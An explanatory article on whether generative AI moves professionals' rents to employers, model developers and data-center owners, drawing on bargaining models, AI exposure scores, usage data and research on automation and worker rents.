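# Whether AI shifts rents from skilled professionals to capital owners

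## Rents, the labor share and who counts as an owner

Doctors, lawyers, programmers and other skilled professionals usually earn more than they could in another line of work. Economists call some of that extra income a rent. Generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request, can now do part of these professionals' work, and economists disagree about where the rent will go. Professionals may keep it, or it may go to their employers, the companies that build AI models, or the owners of the chips and data centers that run them. Customers may also benefit through cheaper legal advice and software.

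Whether AI shifts rents from skilled professionals to capital owners is a question about who receives income, separate from the more familiar question of how many jobs AI will destroy. A profession can lose its rents without losing any jobs, or shrink while its remaining members earn more.

### What counts as a rent

In the broadest usage, a rent is any income above what it takes to get someone to supply their work or their capital. Bivens and Mishel (2013), in *The Pay of Corporate Executives and Financial Professionals as Evidence of Rents*, use the word this way and don't mean it as a criticism. Their example is the top athlete, who would probably play just as much for a far smaller salary, because it would still pay more than any other job on offer.

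*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) defines worker rents more narrowly, as wages above the worker's outside option (what the worker would earn after leaving). This definition excludes extra pay for unpleasant or dangerous work. It also excludes high wages that reward a specialized skill, which make up most of the athlete's salary.

These definitions can give very different amounts of rent for the same worker. A hypothetical surgeon earns $500,000 at one hospital and could earn $480,000 at another or $120,000 outside medicine. Her worker rent, the pay above what she could get in the next-best available job, is $20,000. The $360,000 gap between the second hospital's pay and her pay outside medicine exists largely because few people can operate. To that extent it is a scarcity rent, which is extra pay that lasts only while few people can do the work. Bivens and Mishel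 would count nearly all of the combined $380,000 as rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo would leave out the $360,000, except perhaps whatever part comes from the medical licence.

Some of the disagreement is about timing. The prospect of a high salary persuades a student to spend a decade training as a surgeon, but once trained, she would keep operating for much less. The pay above that lower amount is therefore a necessary incentive before she trains and a rent afterward. A policy or technology that takes it from today's surgeons may look harmless until the next class decides whether to enroll.

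The remaining dispute is about facts. Kaplan and Rauh (2013), in *It's the Market*, attribute the rise in top incomes to market forces, arguing that technology lets very talented people work on a larger scale and so produce and earn more. Bivens and Mishel, writing in the same journal issue, attribute most of the rise to rents. They concede that rents are rarely observable and direct evidence is scarce, which is a large part of why the dispute has lasted.

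The distinction matters for AI. If AI let many more people do the surgeon's work, both hospitals would cut their offers, and her pay might fall by $200,000 while her worker rent stayed at $20,000. Anyone who measured only the gap between her job and the next one in the same profession would miss the whole loss.

### Where professional rents come from

Scarce expertise is the source of professional rents most obviously vulnerable to AI, since a skill stops being scarce once software supplies it. A licence limits who may legally do the work, so it can keep pay up even after the knowledge the work requires has become easy to get.

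Workers can also earn rents from their knowledge of one firm. An engineer who understands a bank's old payment system is expensive to replace, so she can ask for part of the replacement cost as extra pay. In *Declining Worker Power and American Economic Performance*, Stansbury and Summers (2020) distinguish these "quasi-rents", which come from the cost of recruiting and training, from true rents, which come from a firm's power to charge customers more than its costs. Workers can claim part of either, most visibly through union contracts, though union membership in the American private sector has fallen from over a third of workers in the 1950s to about 6 percent. Stansbury and Summers note that firms also share rents without a union, because better pay raises effort and morale or because some managers run the firm partly for its staff.

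A worker who is hard to replace has leverage over her employer, but an employer whose workers find it hard to leave has monopsony power, the ability to pay them less than they add to revenue. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) list three sources of that power: the time and trouble of searching, workers' differing tastes in employers, and a small number of employers to choose from. Lamadon, Setzler and Mogstad (2019), in *Imperfect Competition, Compensating Differentials and Rent Sharing in the U.S. Labor Market*, estimated that the average American worker would give up 14 percent of pay to stay in the current job, and that firms and workers split the total rents about equally. The 14 percent covers all workers, not just professionals, and includes the value of whatever they like about the job besides the pay.

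Employers were taking back rents from workers long before ChatGPT. Stansbury and Summers added up the pay premiums from unions, large firms and high-paying industries, and found that the total fell from 11 percent of net value added in American nonfinancial corporations in 1987 to 6 percent in 2016. They attribute the decline much more to weaker unions, shareholder pressure and outsourcing than to technology. Their total excludes the scarcity rents of a surgeon or a patent lawyer, so it is limited evidence about professionals in particular, but it does show that worker rents can fall without AI.

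### Three groups of owners, and the customers

"Capital owners" covers three groups whose interests conflict. When a law firm uses AI to draft contracts, the firm's owners, who employ the lawyers, pay a model developer, which trains AI models and sells access to them. The developer in turn pays for chips and data centers, which it may own or rent. Each group would like the others to accept thin profit margins.

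*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) argues that model developers will keep the lasting profit. Anyone can rent roughly similar chips, so competition drives down the return on hardware. A trained model and its reputation are hard to copy, so its developer can charge a markup. The paper assumes this markup will exist in the future, since the leading developers were still losing money when the paper was published. The argument also weakens if a rival's model is nearly as good, because competition would then drive down the return on models too.

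*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) argues that a fixed stock of chips earns a rent only while capacity limits how much AI people can use. A shortage of data centers can therefore make their owners rich for some years without making them the long-run winners.

Customers can also gain from AI, because competition can lower the prices they pay. If every law firm drafts contracts at half the cost, the firms may cut their fees. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a developer, the firms that build on its AI model, and consumers. In that theoretical model, cheaper computing always raises both the developer's profit and the consumers' gain.

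Professionals are often owners themselves. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that about 56 percent of American families held some stock in 2025, counting funds and retirement accounts, and 19 percent held shares directly. The amounts are very unequal. Leaving aside pensions and retirement accounts, the wealthiest tenth of households own 88 percent of all household stock and mutual fund holdings, as Federal Reserve data reported in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) show. With retirement accounts included, the figure is about 82 percent.

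Workers in the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be on the better side of that divide. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Morgan Stanley analysis that put median pay at $97,000 in highly exposed occupations and $46,000 in the least exposed. The top fifth of earners held $49.8 trillion in equities and earned $8.3 trillion a year from labor, and the bank calculated that a 4 percent rise in such a household's portfolio would offset a 1 percent fall in its labor income. The bank can't have been comparing dollar for dollar, because 4 percent of the equity is about $2 trillion and 1 percent of the labor income is $83 billion. Presumably it assumed that households spend only a few cents of each dollar they gain on stocks. Households over 55 hold 79 percent of the equity, so younger workers, such as a 27-year-old associate at a law firm, can have an exposed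 job without a portfolio to offset lost income.

Other professionals own the firm they work in. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019) used tax records to link 11 million American firms to their owners. They found that many people in the top 1 percent are consultants, lawyers, doctors and dentists who own small private businesses. To estimate how much of the profit came from the owner's efforts, they studied firms whose high-earning owners died before old age. Profits at these firms fell by 82 percent relative to similar firms. Retirements had nearly the same effect, and after averaging across groups of top earners, the team classified about three-quarters of such profit as a return to the owner's human capital. They count connections and a talent for extracting rents as human capital, so not all of this return reflects skill.

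A law partner who replaces associates' hours with AI therefore gains as an employer while remaining a skilled professional, so some members of the profession are owners and others are workers. In medicine, fewer professionals are now owners. The share of American physicians in private practice fell from 60.1 percent in 2012 to 42.2 percent in 2024, according to Garvey's *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *Doctors continue to shift away from private practice* reports that the share with an ownership stake in their practice fell from 53.2 to 35.4 percent over the same years. When AI makes a doctor faster, the gain therefore now goes first to a hospital more often than it used to.

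### How a bargain divides the gain from AI

Labor economists often describe pay as the outcome of a bargain. A worker and an employer produce more together than they would apart, and they split the difference. The bargaining share is the fraction of that joint gain that goes to the worker:

wage = outside option + bargaining share × (output − AI fee − outside option)

Output here means the revenue the worker brings in, and the formula assumes that the employer gets nothing if the worker leaves.

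Suppose that before AI, output is 200, the worker's outside option is 120 and the worker's bargaining share is one half. The joint gain is 200 minus 120, or 80. The worker gets 120 plus half the gain, or 160, and the employer gets the other 40.

Now AI raises output to 240, for a fee of 20. Other employers can use it too, so they need this worker less and her outside option drops to 100. The joint gain is 240 − 20 − 100 = 120. The worker gets her outside option plus half of that gain, so her wage is 100 + 60 = 160 again. The employer's share rises from 40 to 60, and the AI seller gets 20.

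The wage doesn't change because two effects cancel. The worker's bargaining share is one half, so she gets half of any increase in output net of the fee, which adds 10 to her wage. She also loses half of any fall in her outside option, which subtracts 10. Owners therefore get all 40 of the extra output.

Her labor share, the percentage of output or income paid to workers as wages, salaries and benefits, falls from 80 to 67 percent, while her worker rent rises from 40 to 60. Her rent has grown only because her alternative to this job has become worse, so she is no better off. If she loses the job, she now loses 60 a year instead of 40.

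Two changes to the assumptions matter in practice. Competition may force the employer to cut prices, so the same work brings in 220 instead of 240 and customers save 20. Or the employer may be able to manage without the worker. Columbia Business School professor Daniel Keum gave Quartz (2026) the example of a junior law associate who once could claim 20 percent of billings and now bills more but takes 10 percent, because the firm can turn to AI if she asks for more. At those rates, her billings would have to double for her pay to stay level. In the formula, the employer then has its own outside option, which is subtracted from the joint gain before the two sides split it. The last row of the table sets this option at 30.

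| Case | Output | Wage | Employer | AI seller | Worker rent | Worker's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 160 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 80% |
| With AI | 240 | 160 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 67% |
| With AI, prices fall | 220 | 150 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 68% |
| With AI, employer can manage without the worker | 240 | 145 | 75 | 20 | 45 | 60% |

In the third row, the wage falls, but the worker's share of output is slightly higher than in the second. In the fourth row, the worker's pay falls by 15, but her rent is still larger than before AI. None of these measures can replace another, and none of them measures the number of jobs, because the example follows one worker who keeps hers. The economy-wide labor share would fall by less than the table suggests, because part of the 20 that goes to the AI seller is paid to the seller's own staff.

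### What evidence would show a shift to owners

A fall in the labor share does not by itself show that rents have shifted from professionals to owners. Makridis and Johnston compared American industries with more and less exposure to generative AI. They found that the more exposed industries had higher output, employment and wages by 2024, but that workers received only about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. Those workers' share of income fell even as their pay rose, because owners received most of the new income, not because owners took income that professionals already had. Makridis and Johnston leave open whether competition will later reduce the firms' portion of the gain.

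Stronger evidence would show that professionals whose work AI can do are losing pay relative to similar workers whose jobs it barely touches, without an equal fall in what they produce. The comparison is essential because worker rents had already been declining for a long time. The evidence would also have to show that the lost pay became profit for employers, model developers or data-center owners, rather than going to customers through lower prices. Higher profits alone prove little, because they can come from customers paying higher prices. Lichtenberg cites Morgan Stanley's finding that American nonfinancial corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mostly because firms raised prices while their unit costs barely moved.

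Outside options are the hardest part to observe. Acemoglu and Restrepo rely on indirect signs of rents: pay gaps between similar workers in different industries and occupations, the pay people lose after a layoff, and quit rates, since people seldom leave a job that pays unusually well. AI could make the last two misleading. In the worked example, the worker would lose more in a layoff and be less inclined to quit. Both would look like good news about her rent, even though the only change for her was a worse fallback.

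Some apparent shifts of income from labor to capital are only relabeling. Smith and colleagues found that when firms moved to a legal form in which profits are taxed as the owners' personal income, they reported smaller wage bills and larger profits. An owner who reports her salary as profit moves income from labor to capital on paper, but she earns the same as before, apart from the tax.

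## Which skilled tasks AI can do, and when that lowers the value of a skill

AI can reduce a scarcity rent only if it can do the work that makes a professional scarce, or help other people do it. Most research on this starts with an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do or speed up. The scores help identify jobs where pay might change, but they are poor at predicting whether it will rise or fall, because that depends on which tasks AI takes over and who can do the rest.

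### How exposure scores work

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built the best-known scores. They started from O\*NET, an American government database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. For each task, they asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. They labelled a task E0 if the answer was no, E1 if a chatbot alone was enough, and E2 if it would also take software built on top of the model.

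The main score, β (beta), is the share of an occupation's tasks labeled E1 plus half the share labeled E2. The half weight is a judgment, meant to allow for the extra investment that E2 tasks need. Tasks that O\*NET lists as core to the occupation count double.

The table below works out β for a simplified lawyer with six tasks. The tasks and labels are invented for illustration.

| Task | Weight | Label | Score | Weight × score |
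|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft contracts | 2 | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Research precedents in a legal database | 2 | E2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Negotiate settlements | 2 | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Represent clients in court | 2 | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write a newsletter for clients | 1 | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep billing records | 1 | E2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | | | 4.5 |

Dividing 4.5 by 10 gives a β of 0.45. Ignoring the E2 tasks would lower the score to 0.30, and counting them in full would raise it to 0.60, so exposure depends heavily on how soon someone builds the extra software. Human raters gave an average β of 0.43 to real occupations that take four or more years of preparation, including those of lawyers and pharmacists.

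Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations were more exposed to AI on average, whereas robots had mostly threatened manual work. Among workers in jobs that take under three months to learn, none were in an occupation with a β above one half. The share was 34.5 percent in jobs that take two to four years of preparation, usually including a bachelor's degree, and 26 percent in the group with the longest training.

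The labels are rough. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 labeled the same tasks, and they agreed only about two-thirds of the time on the categories behind β. The human raters knew language models well, but they mostly didn't work in the occupations they were judging.

### What changed after 2023

These scores are out of date because the raters had in mind the chatbots of early 2023, which could read and write text but could not carry out a long piece of work on their own. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) keeps the original categories but redefines each one for AI agents, which plan and complete work in many steps.

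Some early findings that reassured professionals have not lasted. In the 2023 scores, occupations that relied on science and critical thinking were less exposed, other skills being equal. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) lists critical thinking among the skills most strongly associated with exposure, along with writing, reading and speaking. The two analyses use different methods, which may explain part of the reversal. To keep its scores from going out of date, *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) rates lasting features of each task, such as how much training data exists for it, instead of what current models can do. Management, science and engineering occupations ranked as the most exposed.

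*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Across all occupations, its scores have a correlation of about 0.92 with β (1 would be perfect agreement). Without the tasks that AI can't physically do, the correlation falls to around 0.4. Most of the agreement is therefore about which jobs involve physical work, and whether a lawyer is more exposed than an accountant depends heavily on which score one uses.

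### Measuring what people use AI for

Another approach is to look at what people already do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches anonymized conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to O\*NET tasks. In the index's March report, Anthropic (2026) found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49 percent of jobs.

The index also separates automation from complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over the task, either with a single instruction or by sending the result back for corrections. It counts as complementary use if the user works through the task with Claude, asks it to check something, or wants to learn. According to the trade publication PPC Land, complementary use made up 53 percent of conversations on Anthropic's consumer chatbot in February 2026, up from 52 percent three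 months earlier.

That near-even split partly reflects the product people were using. In the June report on the index, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, an agent that people use mostly for programming. The median chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one involved a single human prompt. The requests were similar, so a writer's task can move from complementary use to automation when she switches products.

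To compare use with potential, Anthropic combined the index with β in a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts only if AI could speed it up in theory and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Complementary use gets half the weight of automation. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score was 94 percent and observed exposure was 33 percent. Legal limits, missing software and the need for human checking can reduce use. For example, Eloundou and colleagues had rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic found no one using Claude for it.

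Higher exposure still goes with higher pay under the new method. Just before ChatGPT's release, workers in the quarter of jobs with the highest observed exposure earned 47 percent more than workers in jobs with none.

Usage data are also biased, because Claude's users are not representative of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of American employment but 32 percent of consumer Claude conversations and 52 percent of those from business customers. They estimated the effect of AI exposure on employment several times, changing only the source of the usage data. Switching from Anthropic's consumer data to its business data reversed the sign of the estimate. When they reweighted the Anthropic-based scores to match the workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 93 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

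Yin and Ogut also point out that usage logs record people who work with AI but not those it has displaced. If a firm replaces a translator with software, she stops appearing in the data as a translator using AI. The logs therefore contain the least information about the workers whose rents have fallen most.

### Why a high score doesn't mean lower pay

An exposure score estimates the time AI saves. Eloundou and colleagues chose not to distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, so the lawyer's score of 0.45 is consistent with a raise, a pay cut or a layoff.

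Scores built from today's lists of tasks leave out demand for the output. Suppose AI cuts the time needed for a contract from ten hours to five and the price falls by half. If clients then order twice as many contracts, lawyers work the same hours as before. If clients order only 20 percent more, lawyers' hours fall by 40 percent. Brookings, the American research institute, adds that AI may also create new kinds of work, which these scores can't include.

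The value of a skill also depends on the tasks that remain for people to do, which vary among people with the same job title. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those with at least 15 years of experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their work than those in their first year did, by roughly 10 percentage points. The respondents, who were not representative of all workers, most often named work that takes judgment and knowledge of the situation when asked what AI would never be able to do. People tend to acquire both on the job.

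Anthropic's workforce is an early example of what work remains for people when AI does much of the production. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even nontechnical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers were putting more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. Anthropic is an unusual company and sells the AI in question, but the skills it wants are changing in a way that no exposure score would have predicted.

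Exposure scores also leave out ownership. A law partner and her associate share an occupation and so have the same β, even though the partner gains as an employer when AI replaces the associate's hours. The last thing the scores leave out is that AI may let people who aren't lawyers do some of the work. Researchers are now trying two approaches to measuring how many people could do so.

### Whether AI takes the easy tasks or the expert ones

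Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation on pay depends on whether it removes the easy parts of a job or the hard parts. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others. Because only experts can do all of the tasks, novices can't do the job as long as one person has to do the whole bundle.

A hypothetical tax adviser spends 20 hours a week on difficult tax questions, worth $100 an hour, and 20 hours on data entry, worth $20 an hour, so her average pay is $60 an hour. If software takes over the data entry, she can spend all 40 hours on difficult questions and earn $100 an hour. But her clients need only half as many advisers for the same amount of advice, and a newcomer who is good only at data entry can no longer enter the profession.

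If AI answers the difficult questions instead, only the data entry remains. That work pays $20 an hour, and far more people can do it. Clients may buy much more tax help once it is cheap, so employment in the occupation can grow even though the original adviser has lost most of her pay.

The example exaggerates because it holds the value of each kind of work fixed. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give a more careful account of an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. Productivity rises whether the lost tasks are easy or expert. Losing the easy tasks raises wages and leaves employment flat or lower, while losing the expert tasks raises employment and leaves wages flat or lower. Two occupations with the same exposure score can therefore see opposite changes in wages and employment.

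Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over the easy tasks that had made up much of the work of bookkeepers and accounting clerks, according to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Employment fell by a third, and real hourly wages rose by nearly 40 percent. Some of that increase may not reflect raises, because average pay also goes up when the lowest-paid clerks leave. The wage figure also excludes any losses to the clerks who left.

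The theory predicts that automating easy tasks raises professionals' rents by making the remaining experts scarcer relative to the work, while automating expert tasks lowers those rents. Competition may pass the lost rent to customers instead of owners.

Generative AI could raise or lower the value of skills within the same profession. Automating a lawyer's billing records relieves her of an easy task, but automating her contract drafting may remove part of what made her hard to replace. Even then, her licence may protect her pay.

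### How many more people could do the job

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, apply this argument to AI and try to quantify it. Their examples are nurse practitioners who use AI for parts of a diagnosis that once needed a doctor, and paralegals who use AI to prepare documents that once needed an attorney. In such cases, doctors and attorneys may become both more productive and less scarce.

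Hosseini and Lichtinger describe pay as a race between productivity and scarcity. With the kind of demand curve their model uses, the result for one occupation is roughly:

change in pay = (1 − 1/σ) × productivity gain − (1/σ) × growth in the number of workers

Here σ (sigma) measures how strongly customers respond to price, so a 1 percent price cut raises sales by σ percent. Suppose σ is 2 and AI makes each worker 20 percent more productive. That alone raises pay by 10 percent. If 10 percent more workers enter, their entry lowers pay by 5 points, leaving a 5 percent raise. If 30 percent more enter, pay falls by 5 percent overall. If σ is only 0.5, the productivity gain cuts pay by about 20 percent even if no one enters, because customers barely buy more when the price falls.

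Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated how many more workers would qualify for each occupation if they had an AI assistant. They had language models rate how much expertise each O\*NET task needs with and without the assistant, dropped the tasks AI could take over completely, and worked out each occupation's new requirement from the tasks that remained. Occupations with almost the same AI exposure score differed widely in how many more workers would qualify.

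In these results, professionals in the upper-middle of the pay scale become more productive but lose some of their scarcity, because many people are just below the old requirement. At the very top, hardly anyone is close to qualifying, so even a large drop in the requirement lets in few newcomers, and wages rise sharply. Low-wage workers also gain, because some of their colleagues move up and leave fewer people competing for the jobs at the bottom. Overall, the productivity gains outweigh the loss of scarcity, and wage inequality between occupations increases.

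On their own, lower entry barriers reduce inequality. In a version of the model where people need time to retrain, lower barriers cut long-run wage inequality between occupations by about 9 percent, and roughly 80 percent of that reduction happens within nine years. Most of the lost scarcity pay is in the upper half of the wage distribution.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, reach a different conclusion about inequality. In their analysis, AI can make people faster at a task, do the task in their place, or lower the skill the task requires, which they call simplification. Using data that track a group of Americans' careers from 1979 onward, they estimated how skills affect pay and then simulated slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

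In their moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24 percent. Simplification causes most of that narrowing, because it lets less skilled workers compete for jobs that used to be closed to them. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. Among college majors, law, political science and philosophy lose value, and engineering and architecture gain. The occupations that grow most are often those whose relative wages fall most, as Autor and Thompson predict for jobs that lose expert tasks.

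These numbers depend on who uses AI, and less skilled workers have so far been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt accounted for this, the gap between top and bottom still narrowed, by 15 percent, but average wages rose by only 0.3 percent instead of 28 percent.

The two models predict different effects on inequality largely because they treat the most skilled workers differently. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, the most expert occupations get the biggest productivity gains, and few people can enter them. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI can help weaker workers more than stronger ones at the same task. Both models rely on language models' ratings of how AI will change each task, and Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that such ratings are hard to validate. They do cite some early support from Klein Teeselink and Carey, who studied job postings in 39 countries after ChatGPT's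 release. Advertised wages rose where automation raised the expertise a job needed, but not where it lowered it.

Both models assume a competitive labor market, in which workers are paid what they add to revenue, nobody bargains, and no employer has monopsony power. This is a larger limitation for the question of whether rents shift to owners, because the models can show a surgeon losing her scarcity rent to newcomers but not a hospital keeping the gain.

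### Spreading the best workers' know-how

The clearest real-world example of AI making expertise less scarce comes from a call center rather than a profession. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a business software company. The company gave them an AI assistant that read customer chats live and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on the company's past chats, emphasizing what the best agents did.

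The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare the change among agents who had the tool with the change over the same period among those still waiting for it (a difference-in-differences design). Agents with the tool resolved 14 percent more customer problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced and skilled barely gained. In a later version of the paper, the average gain was 15 percent, and the top agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work declined slightly.

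With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. Less skilled agents also came to write more like top agents, which suggests that the tool was passing on the top agents' methods.

The assistant used an early language model, and support agents need far less training than lawyers or doctors, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current AI would do in those professions. But scarcity rents depend on skills being hard to copy, and the company could now give its best agents' methods to every new hire. That should make an experienced agent cheaper to replace, and so reduce the extra pay she can command, even if she works as well as before.

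Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured output but not wages, so the effect on pay is unknown. The novices may have earned more, or the company may have kept the whole gain. The researchers ask whether workers should be paid for the data they provide to AI systems, since the top agents contributed most to the tool and benefited least from it. Some authors have won payment for the use of their books as training data, but an employer normally owns the chats its support agents write at work.

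## Automation in the United States from 1980 to 2016

Pay data on generative AI cover only a few years, but there are decades of data on robots and office software. Using American data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that automation removed worker rents and that firms tended to automate the jobs with the largest rents first. This is the most direct evidence so far that technology can take rents away from workers, although most of the workers who lost rents were not professionals.

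### Why firms automate high-rent jobs first

In their task model, a firm produces something by completing a set of tasks, and it gives each task to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. The same worker can earn more in some tasks than in others:

wage = base wage × wedge

The base wage is what a worker would earn in a job that pays no rent. The wedge equals 1 in those jobs and is above 1 in jobs that pay a rent.

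Unions, licences and bargaining can create a wedge between a worker's pay and the base wage, and so can an employer's difficulty in supervising workers. Suppose a worker who shirks can earn 35 percent of the base wage on the side, and her boss catches and fires her half the time. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula, the firm must pay her at least 1.35 times the base wage, or she would do better by shirking.

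If the base wage is $30 an hour and the wedge is 1.35, the firm pays $40.50 for an hour of work. If a machine can do the same work for $35, the firm saves $5.50 by switching to it. The worker moves to a job at the base wage and loses $10.50. Society is $5 worse off, because the firm has spent $35 to free up an hour of labor worth only $30 elsewhere.

Removing an overpaid job can be inefficient. A firm that has to pay $40.50 an hour hires only as long as an extra hour of work brings in at least that much, so the worker was producing more in her old job than she will in the $30 one. Any machine that costs between $30 and $40.50 an hour is therefore profitable for the firm but wasteful for the economy.

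The wedge also affects which jobs firms automate first. If the $35 machine can do two tasks equally well, and one pays $40.50 and the other $30, the firm automates only the better-paid one. Even if inventors ignore rents, firms will use their inventions most where rents are high. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting loss "rent dissipation". A tool that only makes workers faster at tasks they keep doesn't directly cause rent dissipation, because nobody has to leave a high-rent job.

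### How much rent workers lost

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, ethnicity and immigrant status. They then estimated what share of each group's tasks machines had taken over. For each of 49 industries, they calculated how much of the fall in the labor share was associated with robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery, and assigned that fall to the groups that had done the industry's routine work in 1980.

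Groups with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks to automation, while groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 percent of theirs. With controls for education, gender and changes in industry, a group that lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks had about 20 percent lower pay growth over the period.

Pay could fall like this even if workers earned no rents, because firms needed less of the group's work. To separate the two causes, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared pay losses within each group. The lowest-paid members presumably earn no rent, so their pay falls only as far as the base wage does. A bigger fall among better-paid members therefore suggests lost rents.

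Pay fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles of a group's pay distribution. For every 10 percentage points of a group's tasks lost to automation, pay fell by 25 to 30 percent across most of that range, compared with about 16 percent in the lower part of the distribution. The fall at the 99th percentile was about as small as at the bottom, possibly because machines couldn't yet do some of the best-paid jobs. The extra losses imply that the automated jobs had paid 37 percent more than the workers' alternatives, or 28 percent more after adjusting for working conditions.

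This method compares percentiles rather than following individuals, so it assumes that automation didn't change how workers rank within their group. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also tested whether the exposed groups had moved out of high-rent jobs, using the indirect signs of rent described earlier. Pay gaps between jobs gave an estimate of 39 percent, two measures of how often people quit gave 28 and 45 percent, and pay lost after a layoff gave only 20 percent. The layoff estimate deserves some weight because it compares the same person's pay before and after, so it can't simply reflect abler people holding better jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo settle on 35 percent, the wedge in the example above.

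In their full model of the economy, automation explains 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between the groups. Lost rents account for 10 of the 52 points, and lower demand for the exposed groups' work accounts for the other 42. The exposed groups bear the entire loss of rents, but they share the fall in demand with other workers, because displaced people compete with those workers for jobs.

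### What happened to the productivity gains

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the savings from automation raised productivity by about 3 percent from 1980 to 2016. The move out of high-rent jobs canceled 60 to 90 percent of that gain, depending on whether the rent was 20 or 35 percent. With a 35 percent rent, automation raised average real wages by about 0.5 percent instead of 4.5 percent.

The 60 to 90 percent figure depends heavily on how much cheaper the machines were than the workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied a 30 percent cost saving for industrial robots to all automation. The table extends the $30 example to show why this assumption matters.

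| Case | Wage | Machine cost | Firm saves | Worker loses | Society gains | Worker's loss as share of saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine costs $35 | $40.50 | $35.00 | $5.50 | $10.50 | −$5.00 | 191% |
| Machine 30% cheaper than worker | $40.50 | $28.35 | $12.15 | $10.50 | $1.65 | 86% |
| Machine 30% cheaper, wedge of 1.2 | $36.00 | $25.20 | $10.80 | $6.00 | $4.80 | 56% |
| Machine 60% cheaper than worker | $40.50 | $16.20 | $24.30 | $10.50 | $13.80 | 43% |

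The two cases with a 30 percent saving come close to the published range. With a wedge of 1.35, a machine has to be at least 26 percent cheaper than the worker before society gains anything, so a 30 percent saving is barely enough. AI that did an hour of legal research for a few dollars would save far more than that, and society would gain a lot, but the lawyer would still lose her whole rent.

The table leaves the saving with the firm, but in the full model it reaches customers through lower prices. Firms compete and machines sell for what they cost to make, so nobody earns a lasting profit. The estimates are therefore good evidence that workers lost rents, but very weak evidence that owners gained them. When the machine costs $35, almost half of the worker's loss goes to neither owners nor customers, because it pays for a machine that costs more than her time was worth.

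Acemoglu thinks that firms profit from this kind of automation. He told MIT News that many managers might be happy to lose 1 percent of productivity if profits rose (Dizikes 2026, *Study*). That is plausible, but showing it would require data on firms' profits, and Acemoglu and Restrepo leave analysis of firms' accounts to later research.

### Whether the same would happen to professionals

The workers who lost rents were mostly people without degrees who had unusually good jobs for their level of education. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the rent separately for groups with college degrees and got 38 percent, close to the 32 percent for everyone else, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero.

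Between 60 and 80 percent of the rent loss happened in the 1980s, and the within-group comparison finds no clear loss from 1990 to 2016. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that firms automated the highest-rent tasks first and had less to gain from later automation. If they're right, professionals could now be closer to the position of factory workers in 1980. Generative AI can do tasks that earlier machines couldn't, and firms have only begun to automate them.

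A bigger problem in applying these results to professionals is that the model holds wedges fixed, so the firm can replace the worker but can't cut her pay. Suppose instead that the worker on $40.50 can renegotiate when the $35 machine arrives. The firm won't pay her more than $35, and she won't accept less than $30. If they split the difference, she earns $32.50. She loses $8 and the firm gains $8 without buying the machine, so society loses nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that this case, known as efficient bargaining, is an exception to their argument.

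The evidence suggests that wages were rigid in the jobs studied. The estimates from job moves include only the rents workers lost by leaving high-rent jobs, but are about as large as the estimate from pay within groups. If firms had mostly cut pay and kept their workers, the job-move estimates should have been much smaller.

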